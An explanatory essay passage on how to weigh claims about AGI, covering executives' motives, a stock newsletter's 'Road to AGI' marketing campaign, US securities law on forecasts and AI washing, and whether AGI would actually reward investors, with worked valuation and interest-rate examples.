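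A speaker's motive affects how much their statement should count as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a chief executive then says it will. If the executive would say this 95% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, the listener's estimate should rise only to about 34%. If the same claim came from a different speaker, who would make it 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to 72%. Even the biased executive's claim raises the estimate slightly, so lowering it because the speaker is selling something would be a mistake.

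The term "artificial intelligence" was also meant to raise money, though it named a real subject. Merchant quotes John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, who said he invented it because "we were trying to get money for a summer study in 1956". Merchant concludes that by 2024 AGI had likewise become purely a marketing term, cut off from research. That was an overstatement, since Morris, Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues have all tried to define and measure AGI.

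A founder's sincerity is weak evidence that a forecast about AGI is right. Investors tend to fund the most convincing founders, who have often convinced themselves. If a hundred people make honest but mistaken guesses about when AGI will arrive, some too early and some too late, the ones with early dates will find it easier to raise a billion dollars. The heads of the largest companies could then all be honest and still be too optimistic as a group.

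### Telling belief from salesmanship

Private records are among the best evidence of motive, because their writers had no customer to persuade. Some of OpenAI's early emails are public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He added that if it was going to happen, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Three months earlier he had written on his blog that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. His private worry is consistent with his public one, which is some evidence that he was sincere. The rivalry with Google also supports Merchant's view that OpenAI was partly a way for Musk and Altman to hold a competitor back. In November 2015 Musk wrote about the value of "having the public root for us to succeed".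 All of these motives were probably present at once.

Sacrifices are also evidence of sincerity, if they are larger than a cynic would make. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model in its own research is a small sacrifice. Postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks was a larger one, in a market where the leader changes every few months. Individuals have sometimes risked or given up more, relative to what they had. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth. Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September, had joined only that year, drawn by its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI. Technology companies usually hand over an employee's shares gradually, so someone who leaves within a year, just before the shares go on sale, presumably gives up a lot. Coxon thought his former colleagues' work on safety was sincere but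 hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

Musk's company and Anthropic make vaguer or milder claims to shareholders, where they face legal liability, than their executives make elsewhere. Musk's forecast at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 had a deadline of the end of 2027. Four months later, his company told investors that AI was "rapidly converging toward AGI" but gave no year. Anthropic's executives warn about catastrophe in essays, but its prospectus barely mentions the subject. Lawyers delete predictions that might turn out to be wrong, so the difference doesn't prove that Musk or Amodei disbelieves what he says in public. It does suggest that neither company was willing to defend the more dramatic claims in court.

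A company's contracts may be the hardest evidence to fake about whether it believes its own claims about AGI. SpaceX tells investors that AGI is approaching rapidly and that the companies with the most computing power will win in AI. Yet it has rented hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic, one of the companies most likely to reach AGI first. A company that expected the race to be decided in the next year or two would probably want those chips for itself. SpaceX says it has enough for its own models, and it can take the rented chips back with 90 days' notice if that changes. It may also be content for a rival to win as long as the rival pays rent.

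## How stock newsletters sell AGI, and what the law requires

A stock newsletter can make bolder claims about AGI than SpaceX or Anthropic would put in a prospectus, because its publisher sells opinions about shares rather than the shares themselves. InvestorPlace's "Road to AGI" campaign, in which Fry called AGI a "point of no return", ran from July 2024 until at least May 2025. Its free articles introduced readers to the term and led them to a subscription offer.

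### From a free article to a paid subscription

The campaign began in Smart Money, Fry's free newsletter. In July 2024, InvestorPlace's *What “AGI” Is… and How to Get Ready for It* introduced AGI with Ray Kurzweil's predictions of humanlike AI by 2029 and superhuman AI by 2045. Fry then promised an "investment blueprint for the advent of AGI" to members of The Speculator, his premium service, and told everyone else to wait for a video event.

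| Date | What readers got for free | Where it led |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | An article about Kurzweil and AGI | The coming event, and reports for paying members |
| August 2024 | The Road to AGI Summit, with one stock idea | The Speculator |
| December 2024 | Answers to readers' questions, and a report on seven stocks for 2025 | A presentation by TradeSmith, a sister company |
| January 2025 | The *1,000 Days to AGI* broadcast | Fry's choice of companies for the "pre-AGI" market |
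| May 2025 | A filmed conversation with a colleague | A "Final Warning" broadcast |

A reader could follow these links for some time before anyone asked for money. The January article named no companies to buy. Instead, Fry sent readers to a free video where they could find out "how to learn more about these companies".

MarketWise, which owns InvestorPlace, says in its annual report (*Form 10-K*, 2026) that its free publications are a significant source of new paying customers, although most free readers never pay. At the end of 2025, the company had about 2 million subscribers, of whom about 374,000 paid. Subscriptions cost about $100 to $5,000 a year, and the average customer was at or near retirement age. More than half of billings in 2025 came from people who had subscribed for over four years, so a new customer can be worth far more than the first payment.

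InvestorPlace's *Would you pay $40,000 for a single great idea?*, a sales page for The Speculator, makes the price seem low by comparing it with what hedge funds spend. It describes managers who "happily buy" research for more than $40,000 a year and offers work of similar quality for "a fraction of the price". But $40,000 is only 0.0004% of a $10 billion fund. Someone with $100,000 invested who paid MarketWise's top price of $5,000 would have to beat the market by five percentage points a year to recover the fee.

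### The arguments in the campaign

Fry's definition of AGI became more ambitious than his evidence supported. In January 2025 he described AGI as AI "with its own version of free will", and compared it to a pocket calculator that switches itself on and decides which sums to do. As evidence that it was close, he cited OpenAI's new reasoning models and Altman's statement that the company knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". OpenAI's traditional definition concerns economically valuable work and doesn't require free will, so even if Altman was right, his statement didn't show that the AI Fry described was close.

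The campaign relied heavily on quotations from well-known people. Fry's answers to readers, reprinted in InvestorPlace's *A Look Back From 2024* (December 2024), included three. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had already started to "feel" AGI in 2023. Musk expected AI to pass human intelligence by the end of 2025, which didn't happen. Legg put the chance of AGI by 2028 at 50%. Fry reported Legg's forecast fairly but drew the wrong conclusion from it. He told readers that AGI "will be upon us soon", although Legg thought it equally likely that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2028.

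In the same article, Fry admitted that he didn't know when AGI would arrive, but added that it might be "months, weeks, or even mere days away". The two statements are compatible, because someone who doesn't know when AGI will arrive can't rule out the next few days, but they give a reader no reason to act this week.

Fry's pitch depended on the claim that professional investors hadn't noticed AGI, because an opportunity that everyone knows about is unlikely to be cheap. InvestorPlace's *The Arrival of AGI Is Imminent* promised to show how Wall Street was "asleep at the wheel". Yet Nvidia had briefly become the world's most valuable listed company in June 2024, largely because of demand for its AI chips. An editor's note above Fry's own August email mentioned that the world's richest people were raising "trillions of dollars" to build AGI. Many investors probably did think at the time that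 AGI was far off, so Fry could reply that they had noticed AI but not AGI. But he offered no survey of fund managers or analysis of share prices to support this.

By May 2025 the campaign relied more on fear. In *AGI Is Coming*, Fry presented Blockbuster, Kodak and BlackBerry as companies that new technology had taken by surprise. He called AGI "another potentially extinction-level event" and told readers to adapt or join those companies "in the dustbin of history".

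Kodak is a poor example of a company that failed to see what was coming. One of its engineers built a digital camera in 1975, and the company later sold millions of digital cameras, but it had trouble making as much money from them as it had from film. A saver is also in a different position from Kodak's managers, who had a business to rescue. A saver with a broad index fund would have owned a little of both Kodak and the companies that replaced it.

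In a postscript to the "Final Warning" message, Fry also invited readers to a colleague's "Liberation Day 2.0 Summit" on May 28, about President Trump's economic policies. The event came with a free stock pick that could supposedly earn investors $5,000 to $15,000 in the coming months.

### What counts as an AGI stock

In January 2025 Fry admitted that the stock market "does not offer any pure-play AGI companies", meaning companies whose whole business is AGI. He recommended "indirect plays" instead. This was accurate at the time, and more candid than much of the campaign. (Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have since filed to sell shares to the public.)

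The indirect investments covered much of the economy. Fry told readers that AGI would benefit data centres, metals, energy, software, chips, robotics and healthcare. He added "stealth" investments in ordinary firms, such as shipping and travel companies, that might use AI to cut costs. In July 2024 he had recommended investing in "things that AI can never be", and in May 2025 he promised to explain why "boring" industries like agriculture might do best. A list this broad is almost certain to include some investments that make money, whether or not AGI arrives.

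The argument for platinum shows how weak the connection to AGI could be. Fry wrote that electronics and other technology accounted for only 3% of platinum demand, and that AI could make this part grow by double digits for several years. At 15% a year, it would double in five years, which would raise total platinum demand by about 3% if nothing else changed. A small increase can still move the price if supply is tight, but carmakers, who use platinum to clean exhaust fumes, could easily cancel it out by buying slightly less.

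### The thousand-day countdown

Fry started his count on September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, so the thousand days end on June 9, 2027. Someone who first saw the broadcast's title in January 2025 would probably take it to mean autumn 2027, several months later. Fry called 1,000 days "the far end" of when AGI would be achieved. Slightly confusingly, the same article says that the world might be unrecognisable "1,000 days from now", which would be early October 2027.

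Fry's countdown has about six months left, so it hasn't failed. It is bolder than most newsletter forecasts because it has a date and Fry says he is "convinced" of it. If AI meets a demanding definition of AGI by next June, he will deserve credit, since the central estimate on Metaculus in early 2025 was about five years away.

Fry never said what would count as success. He could already claim success by quoting Jensen Huang or citing OpenAI's statement that Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. A critic could insist that AGI requires free will, and the forecast would fail, or at least nobody would know how to test it. Fry could have avoided this by choosing a published test and a passing score in advance.

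*Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, which the AI consultant Alan D. Thompson maintains, is easier to check. Thompson also sells a newsletter, but the countdown lists dated milestones, including entries from November 2026, with his reasons for counting them. It uses the average human as the standard for AGI and has a separate checklist for superhuman AI. The weight he gives each milestone is his own opinion, but readers who disagree can see which milestones moved the count.

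### The record of the recommended stocks

No independent audit of the campaign's recommendations appears to be public, but an editor's note in InvestorPlace's *The AGI Race Is on* credits Fry with gains of about 100% on Amazon and Alphabet shares, and between 100% and 330% on several calls, including one on the glassmaker Corning. A call is an option to buy a share at a fixed price before a certain date. It can multiply in value if the share rises, but it expires worthless if the share price doesn't pass the fixed price in time.

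A list of winners doesn't show whether subscribers made money. Suppose a service recommends 40 trades of equal size, and five gain 150% while the other 35 lose half their value. The service can truthfully advertise five gains of 150%, but a subscriber who made every trade would have lost 25%. Fry's results may be excellent, but InvestorPlace's list isn't enough to judge them. A subscriber would need every recommendation with its dates, and the return from an index fund over the same period.

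It is also unclear how many of these gains had anything to do with AGI. Stansberry Research's October 2025 podcast description, *Tiptoe Away From the Ground Zero of AI*, credits Fry with gains of more than 100% in Amazon and Corning, two of the companies on InvestorPlace's list, but attributes the gains to his method of finding industry leaders that have fallen on hard times. Both explanations could be true, since a cheap share can also benefit from AI, but an investor who had never heard of AGI might have made the same purchases.

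The podcast's title also suggests a change of emphasis. A little over a year into the countdown, Fry was presenting the case for moving away from the centre of the AI boom. This fits his earlier view that the companies using AI would eventually do better than those building it. So even a reader who accepted everything he said about AGI wouldn't have known whether to buy or sell Nvidia.

### Other newsletters

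Other publishers market AI stocks in much the same way, though they don't always use the term AGI. In September 2025, Stock Picker's Corner offered a guide to AI agents called "2 Stocks That Could Double" in its *Free Reports*. Earlier that year, it had used SpaceX, which was still private, to advertise a publicly traded rival.

Panic Drop's *AI is creating winners and losers right now* offers subscribers the writer's full portfolio and every trade, which is better than a selection of winners because subscribers can see the losses too. But it also tells them "You are not buying a newsletter" and promises a growing library of research that should be worth more in six months than today. Both publishers rely on the fear of missing an AI boom, although neither offer depends on AGI arriving by a particular date.

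### Why newsletters are mostly exempt from registration

People in the United States who give investment advice for a living normally have to register as investment advisers, usually with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Registered advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which means they must put the clients' interests first. Because of a court case involving a man who had stolen from a client, neither requirement applies to most newsletter publishers.

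In 1981 the SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's company, after his convictions for misappropriating a client's money, tampering with evidence to hide a fraud and stealing from a bank. Lowe continued to publish investment newsletters, so the SEC sued to stop him. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), all eight U.S. Supreme Court justices who took part agreed that he could keep publishing them.

Five of them based this on the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. They concluded that Congress had wanted to regulate personal advice without licensing the press, and had therefore excluded any "bona fide" financial publication "of general and regular circulation". A publication qualifies if it meets three conditions:

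- Its advice is impersonal and doesn't respond to the needs of any particular client.
- It contains genuine, disinterested commentary, not a promoter's advertising for a stock.
- It appears regularly, and the publisher doesn't time it to events in the market.

Lowe's newsletter had promised two issues a month and produced eight in fifteen months. The majority still considered it regular enough, because nothing suggested he had timed the issues to specific market activity or to events affecting the securities industry. The other three justices thought Lowe was an adviser and that Congress had meant to cover him. They agreed with the result only because stopping him from publishing altogether would violate the First Amendment.

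MarketWise relies on this exclusion. It says it collects no information about whether an investment suits a subscriber, and it could lose the exclusion if it began giving personal advice. A retired teacher living on her savings may therefore receive the same recommendation to buy a risky option as a 30-year-old banker, whereas a registered adviser would have to consider the difference between them.

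The monthly newsletters behind the "Road to AGI" campaign probably qualify for the exclusion. The free summits are a harder case, because the majority in *Lowe* said that the exclusion doesn't cover bulletins responding to "episodic market activity", or advertised lists of stocks "that are sure to go up". A one-off event about a trade "setting up right now" arguably comes close to this. But a challenge would probably fail, because InvestorPlace used the events mainly to advertise subscriptions, Fry wrote only that readers "could" get rich, and everyone got the same advice.

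### Fraud and undisclosed payments

The exclusion doesn't protect a publisher who lies. The majority in *Lowe* noted that the government can still use the mail fraud law, and that the SEC had recently won a case against a newsletter publisher under its general anti-fraud rule. These laws can also apply to "scalping", in which an editor buys a stock, recommends it and sells after subscribers push up the price.

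In 2002 Pirate Investor, the Porter Stansberry company that later became MarketWise, sold a $1,000 report containing a supposed inside tip about a uranium company, which it attributed to one of that company's executives. A federal judge found that Stansberry had made false statements about what the executive told him, and ordered the defendants to pay about $1.5 million. An appeals court upheld the judgment in 2009. Stansberry would have been much safer legally if he had only predicted that the share price would double, without making false claims about a source.

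Publishers must also tell readers if somebody has paid them to promote a stock. The federal statute *15 USC 77q* makes it illegal to describe a security in return for payment from its issuer, an underwriter or a dealer "without fully disclosing" the payment and its amount. SEC lawyers also argued that the section requires full disclosure in the *Division of Enforcement's Response to Respondent's Motion for a Ruling*. If a robotics company paid a newsletter $50,000 to call it "the best AGI stock", the newsletter would have to disclose the payment and its amount.

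This rule doesn't cover subscription fees, which are most newsletters' main source of income. MarketWise says it isn't paid by the companies behind the investments it features. A publisher can therefore obey the rule and still have a strong motive to exaggerate, because frightening or exciting readers sells subscriptions. MarketWise also has a motive to be accurate, since it warns its shareholders that disappointing research would drive subscribers away.

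The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive marketing, can act when the advertising itself misleads people. In 2021 another newsletter publisher, Agora Financial, agreed to pay more than $2 million to settle FTC charges that it tricked older people into buying publications that promised either a cure for diabetes or a way to collect money from a supposed government programme. State agencies have similar powers. MarketWise reports that it has received inquiries from some of them, which isn't evidence that it broke the law.

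### False claims about AI

The SEC has brought a series of cases over "AI washing", or exaggerated claims about what a company's AI can do (Corporate Compliance Insights). The first, in March 2024, were against the advisory firms Delphia and Global Predictions (Fortune, 2024). *The First Real Test* (2026), by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies against such charges, describes the cases up to June 2026. The most recent case in the table is *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (SEC, 2026).

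| SEC case | What investors or clients heard | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, March 2024 | AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" | The firm had no such capability | $225,000 penalty |
| Kubient's former chief executive, September 2024 | Its AI caught about 300% more advertising fraud than rival products | The company had analysed no actual data | Guilty plea in a parallel criminal case; a year and a day in prison |
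| Founder of Nate, April 2025 | AI completed shopping orders without human help | Call-centre workers placed them; automation was "effectively zero" | Pleaded not guilty; case continuing in June 2026 |
| GenesisAI, August 2026 | Revenue would reach as much as $250 million by 2024 | The forecasts "lacked any reasonable basis" | Settled without admitting the allegations |

Most of these cases concern what a product could do at the time, which investigators can check. Nate's founder allegedly told investors that the app succeeded without human help more than 93% of the time, while contractors in the Philippines were filling in the orders. The case may be the first of its kind to reach trial. The companies in earlier cases generally settled, so, as Quinn Emanuel notes, nobody has fully tested how far liability for AI washing extends.

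The GenesisAI case is more relevant to AGI claims, because the SEC challenged the company's forecasts. The start-up raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, or about $1,300 each, for an online marketplace where companies would buy AI products. According to the SEC, the marketplace was still in testing until 2022 and never became commercially viable. It also said that the company's waiting list of customers didn't exist, and that the founder based the company's valuation of more than $200 million on subjective estimates. The SEC alleged only negligence, so it didn't have to show that he meant to deceive anyone.

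The founder agreed to pay about $109,000, roughly 2% of what the company had raised. A penalty that small may not discourage a promoter who hopes to raise millions. Still, the case shows that presenting numbers as predictions doesn't protect a company that has no reasonable basis for them.

### Forecasts, opinions and vague praise

American courts don't generally hold people liable for an honest forecast that turns out to be wrong. They look at whether the speaker believed it and had some basis for it. Someone who publicly predicts AGI by 2028 while privately expecting it in 2040 could be liable for misleading investors, even if AGI arrives in 2028.

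The law treats opinions similarly. In *Omnicare*, a 2015 case about statements in share-offering documents, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it is mistaken. But an opinion can mislead if it contains a false fact or leaves out important facts about its basis. "We believe our tests show that AGI is close" would be risky if the company had run no tests, or if most of its researchers had told management the opposite.

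Courts mostly ignore vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, because they think no reasonable investor would rely on it. A good example is Fry's description of what AGI might bring, "the greatest period of wealth creation that mankind has ever known". But a company or publisher may use such phrases because they work on some people, and the reasonable investor a judge has in mind may be more sceptical than the person who bought the subscription.

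These rules give companies a reason to be vague about AGI. If a company says it is "rapidly converging toward AGI" without defining AGI or giving a date, investors have almost nothing to disprove, whereas they could clearly show that it had missed a target of building a system that scores 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities by 2028. This may be one reason why SpaceX's prospectus doesn't define AGI.

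### Why a first share sale is different

A 1995 law gives companies whose shares already trade extra protection for their forecasts. Investors usually can't win a private lawsuit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and included meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection, called a safe harbour, covers companies and people acting for them, but not independent newsletters. It also doesn't stop the SEC from bringing a case.

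The U.S. Code excludes from this protection any statement "made in connection with an initial public offering", which is a company's first sale of shares to the public. The usual explanation is that such a company has no history of public forecasts for investors to check and has an unusually strong reason to be optimistic. People who buy shares in the offering can also sue over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that the company intended to deceive them.

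A company going public still has some protection. An older SEC regulation, Rule 175, protects forecasts in official filings if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis. Under the courts' "bespeaks caution" doctrine, specific warnings can also make an optimistic forecast harmless when investors read the two together. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) describes this doctrine as an important defence when the other protections aren't available, although its details vary between federal courts and it doesn't protect a company that meant to deceive.

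Separate "gun-jumping" rules limit what companies may say outside the prospectus around a share offering. The SEC may soon loosen them. In May 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, said he would welcome reform, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). He thought the rules, then more than twenty years old, no longer matched how businesses communicate. Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026) reports a proposal to allow more ordinary business communication around offerings. The proposal wouldn't make false statements legal, but executives of AI companies, who talk about AGI in podcasts and essays all year, would probably find it useful.

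### Three sentences about AGI

A newsletter could print "AGI will create more wealth than you ever imagined" with little legal risk, because the sentence is vague praise combined with a prediction and mentions no security, amount or date. The risk would be greater if the publisher added that its past AGI picks had earned subscribers an average of 80% when they had actually lost money. That is a statement of fact, and anyone with the trading records could disprove it.

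The legal position of a statement like "We expect to build AGI by the end of 2028" depends on who writes it and where. A newsletter editor who honestly believed this about a company would be fairly safe. A company whose shares already trade could use the 1995 safe harbour if it gave proper warnings. A company that made the forecast in a prospectus for its first share sale would need to believe it, have a reasonable basis for it and disclose any important facts that undermined it. An internal plan that put AGI in 2035 would be very damaging evidence in court.

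**"Our AGI does the accounts of 400 companies without human help."** Suppose people in a call centre correct most of the accounts. The company might defend the word "AGI" by pointing out that experts disagree about what it means. That defence wouldn't cover the number of customers or the absence of human help, which are factual claims about the present. If investors relied on those claims, the case would be much like Nate's.

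## Whether the arrival of AGI would reward investors

A forecast of AGI can be honest, legal and correct, and still be a poor reason to buy a share. An investor needs five premises to get from "AGI is coming" to "buy now":

1. AGI arrives within the investor's period.
2. It raises profits greatly.
3. AI suppliers keep those profits, rather than their customers or rivals.
4. The company the investor chose is among the winners.
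5. Its shareholders keep their claim on the money.

Each premise assumes that the ones above it are true. Even if all five hold, an investor who pays too much for the share can still lose money.

### From AGI to profits

Some well-informed forecasters expect AGI before 2030, while others think it is decades away. Investors need to know the date more precisely than most people do, because they may have to sell in a particular year to pay for retirement or repay a lender. Someone who bought AI shares with a loan due in 2030 could be ruined if AGI arrived in 2034.

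The argument for large profits is that AI doing a tenth of the world's paid work would be doing work that now earns people trillions of dollars a year in wages. Customers already pay a lot for less capable systems. According to *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026.

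But a technology can save a great deal of money without raising profits for long. Suppose ten accountancy firms each replace half their staff with AI. The first firm to do it earns more for a while, though slow adoption would delay that gain. Once all ten have done it, any of them can win clients by cutting its fees, so most of the savings end up with the clients.

Servaas Storm, an economist at Delft University of Technology, doubted that the profits would come. In *The AI Bubble and the U.S. Economy* (2025), he argued that larger models would not lead to AGI, that returns were diminishing rapidly, and that a speculative bubble was therefore about to burst. The claim about diminishing returns now looks wrong, because AI helped prove famous theorems the following year. But AI shares could still be in a bubble, because share prices can collapse even when the technology works.

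### What happened to investors in railways and the internet

Railways transformed Britain, but many of the people who paid for them lost money. The country had about 2,000 miles of track in 1843 and about 6,000 by 1850. Railway shares roughly doubled in price between 1843 and 1845, then fell by about two-thirds by 1850. Parliament had approved so many lines, some between the same towns, that companies had to share the traffic. Passengers and manufacturers got cheaper transport partly because investors had built too many lines.

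Something similar happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. They were right that internet traffic would grow enormously, but they built far more capacity than customers needed at the time. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, and their shareholders lost almost everything. Other companies later used the cheap capacity to sell video. Overbuilding AI data centres might be worse, because their chips go out of date within a few years, while fibre lasts for decades.

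The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had kept only about 2% of the value their innovations created, with most of the rest going to consumers. An AI company could still become very rich on a 2% share if AGI created enough value, but a pitch's valuation based on AGI's entire benefit to the economy would be far too high if the same split held.

AI suppliers might keep more than that if few companies can build the best models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI employee whom Fry quoted, now runs a hedge fund. He compares the leading AI laboratories to makers of jet engines. Airlines compete fiercely, but only a few companies can sell them engines. The comparison works if one or two laboratories pull ahead. So far several have stayed within months of each other, so customers have alternatives.

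Choosing the winner is hard even when an industry has one. In early 2000, an investor who was sure that people would need to search the web could buy shares in Yahoo or Lycos, but not in Google, which didn't sell shares to the public until 2004. The investor could also buy shares in Amazon, but these lost more than 90% of their value between late 1999 and autumn 2001. Shareholders who held on eventually made very large profits, though any who had bought with borrowed money would almost certainly have had to sell before the price recovered.

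Investors who buy a broad index fund don't have to pick winners, but they also own the companies that lose. Aschenbrenner told his investors in November 2026 that 80% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, would lose most of their value, according to 凤凰网. If companies making up 80% of a fund's value lost 60% each, the other 20% would have to rise to 3.4 times their starting price for the fund to break even. However, Aschenbrenner's 80% is a share of the number of companies, not of the index's value, and a few giants make up a large part of that value. He also has doubts about some of those giants, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, according to 虎嗅网's *前OpenAI研究员阿申布伦纳：AI已开始加速自身研发，2028年或迎来超级智能* (2026).

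### Whether shareholders would keep their claim

OpenAI advised its early investors to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation", because it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". It also capped what investors could earn, at 100 times their money for those in the first round. It later replaced these capped stakes with ordinary shares.

The warning is hard to refute, though it is easy to mock because OpenAI was raising billions of dollars at the time. If AGI made nearly everything cheap, a shareholder might receive a huge profit in full and find that it hardly changed their life. If AGI killed everyone, no shareholders would be left to receive a profit. Between these extremes, a government facing mass unemployment might tax AI profits heavily or take over the companies. Britain took over its railways in 1948 and gave the shareholders government-backed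 stock in exchange.

Ordinary financing can also reduce a shareholder's claim. An AI company that needs hundreds of billions of dollars for chips may issue many new shares. If its total value rises fivefold while the number of shares doubles, each share is worth only two and a half times as much as before. A company that borrows instead must pay its lenders before its shareholders.

On the other hand, property rights have survived electricity, computers and two world wars in many countries. Shareholders are numerous, they vote, and many of them are pension funds. A government might also prefer to tax AI profits moderately every year rather than seize a company and have to run it. It seems reasonable to give this premise a high probability over five years in a country with stable courts, but that is harder to defend over thirty years, or in a world where most people no longer earn wages.

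### A worked example

Suppose a share costs 100 today. In five years it will be worth 500 if all five premises hold, and 70 if any of them fails. The investor wants 8% a year to make the risk worthwhile.

If each premise has a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the probability that all five hold is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The expected price in five years is 17% of 500 plus 83% of 70, or about 142. At 8% a year, 1 grows to 1.47 in five years, so the value today is 142 divided by 1.47, or about 97.

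| Chance of each premise | Chance that all five hold | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 70 |
| 70% | 17% | 97 |
| 80% | 33% | 144 |
| 90% | 59% | 220 |
| Certain | 100% | 340 |

If the chance that AI suppliers keep their profits is 70%, the share is slightly overpriced, and if it is 80%, the share is a bargain. Hardly anyone can tell which figure is right, so two sensible people could study the same company and disagree about whether to buy it. The example doesn't show that AI shares are a bad investment, and a critic who finds a weakness in one premise hasn't shown that the price is too high.

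A seller who treats all five premises as certain values the share at 340, about three and a half times the 97 it is worth if each premise is 70% likely. Most sellers are careful to claim certainty only about AGI and let readers assume the rest. If AGI is certain to arrive in time but the other four premises stay at 70%, the value rises only to about 118.

Certainty also encourages people to bet too much. At 80% for each premise, the share is worth far more than it costs, but its buyer still loses money two times out of three. Investing 2% of one's savings at those odds could be sensible, while investing all of them could be reckless. Someone who thinks the outcome is certain has no reason to limit the bet or to avoid borrowing for it.

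The assumed value of 70 without AGI deserves as much attention as the 500. If the company's ordinary business would instead be worth 120 in five years without AGI, the share is worth about 125 today, assuming a 70% probability for each premise. An investor might therefore learn more from studying the company's existing customers than from reading another AGI forecast.

A good argument for buying a share doesn't justify paying any price for it. At 150, the share in the example would be too expensive even for someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true. Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. The internet grew about as much as its admirers had hoped, and Cisco's annual revenue roughly tripled over the next 25 years, but its shares didn't regain their 2000 peak until December 2025.

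### What interest rates suggest about AGI

If markets already expected AGI, there would be less to gain from buying before it arrives. Share prices aren't enough to tell whether markets expect AGI, because AI shares can be expensive for many reasons. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore looked at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation.

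They consider two extreme outcomes, AI that raises world economic growth above 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. In either case, people have less reason to save. Someone who expects to be far richer in ten years would rather spend now, and so would someone who expects to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. A standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule, expresses this roughly as

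real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of death + (a × growth)

where *a* measures how much people dislike having much more to spend in one year than in another. With impatience at 1%, no extra risk of death and *a* equal to 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow and his co-authors checked the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, along with inflation forecasts for 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. No country in their data had growth close to 30%, so applying the result to AGI means extrapolating far beyond the data.

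Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument, and they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. In *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin told Beckworth (2026) that the 30-year real rate in the United States had risen to 2.75% by March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the normal range. Halperin thinks this rate rules out strong confidence in explosive growth soon, but doesn't rule out growth of 5%, or a boom like that of the late 1990s in which AI companies make a lot of money.

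It also leaves room for a modest chance of an extreme outcome. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that AI will make money worthless to them within 30 years, through abundance or extinction. They should then pay about 10% less for a bond that repays them in 30 years. The lower price adds only about 0.4 percentage points to the yearly interest rate, which would be hard to notice among everything else that moves rates. A 50% chance would add about 2.4 points. Long-term rates have risen by about 3 points since the worst of the pandemic, although Halperin attributes this mostly to central banks fighting inflation.

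Several economists have questioned whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth AGI brings. If AGI only gave people more of what they already buy, they would have little reason to save for it. But if it might offer something new, such as thirty extra years of healthy life, they might save a lot to afford it.

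Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, raises a more worrying objection, which Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises. In his model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year, yet the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. People who own risky assets such as shares grow much richer, while the people whose savings set the price of safe bonds can expect less of the gains.

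In Maresca's model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% a year to over 20%. At a required return of 20%, the share in the worked example is worth about 85, down from 144, to someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true. Chow and colleagues find that faster growth could raise or lower share prices, because it would increase future profits but also raise interest rates, which would reduce the present value of those profits.

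So an investor could be right that markets underrate AGI and still not know which way to bet on shares. Under Chow and colleagues' theory, the clearer bet would be against long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, but that bet could also lose money under Maresca's theory.

### Bond yields around model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied how bond investors respond to news about AI. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they measured changes in US government bond yields, the returns investors get for holding the bonds.

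Bond yields fell around the release of AI models, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If AI progress had made investors expect much faster growth, yields should have risen. The fall often began before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had the models.

A tenth of a point is a large move for this market, but other news could have caused it. To check, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, keeping the number in each year the same, and counted how many sets produced a change as extreme. For 10-year bonds in the three weeks either side of a release, less than 1% did. The evidence is weaker over longer periods and under a different test that shifts the bond data in time. After they corrected for testing many bonds at once, the result for six weeks either side was no longer statistically significant.

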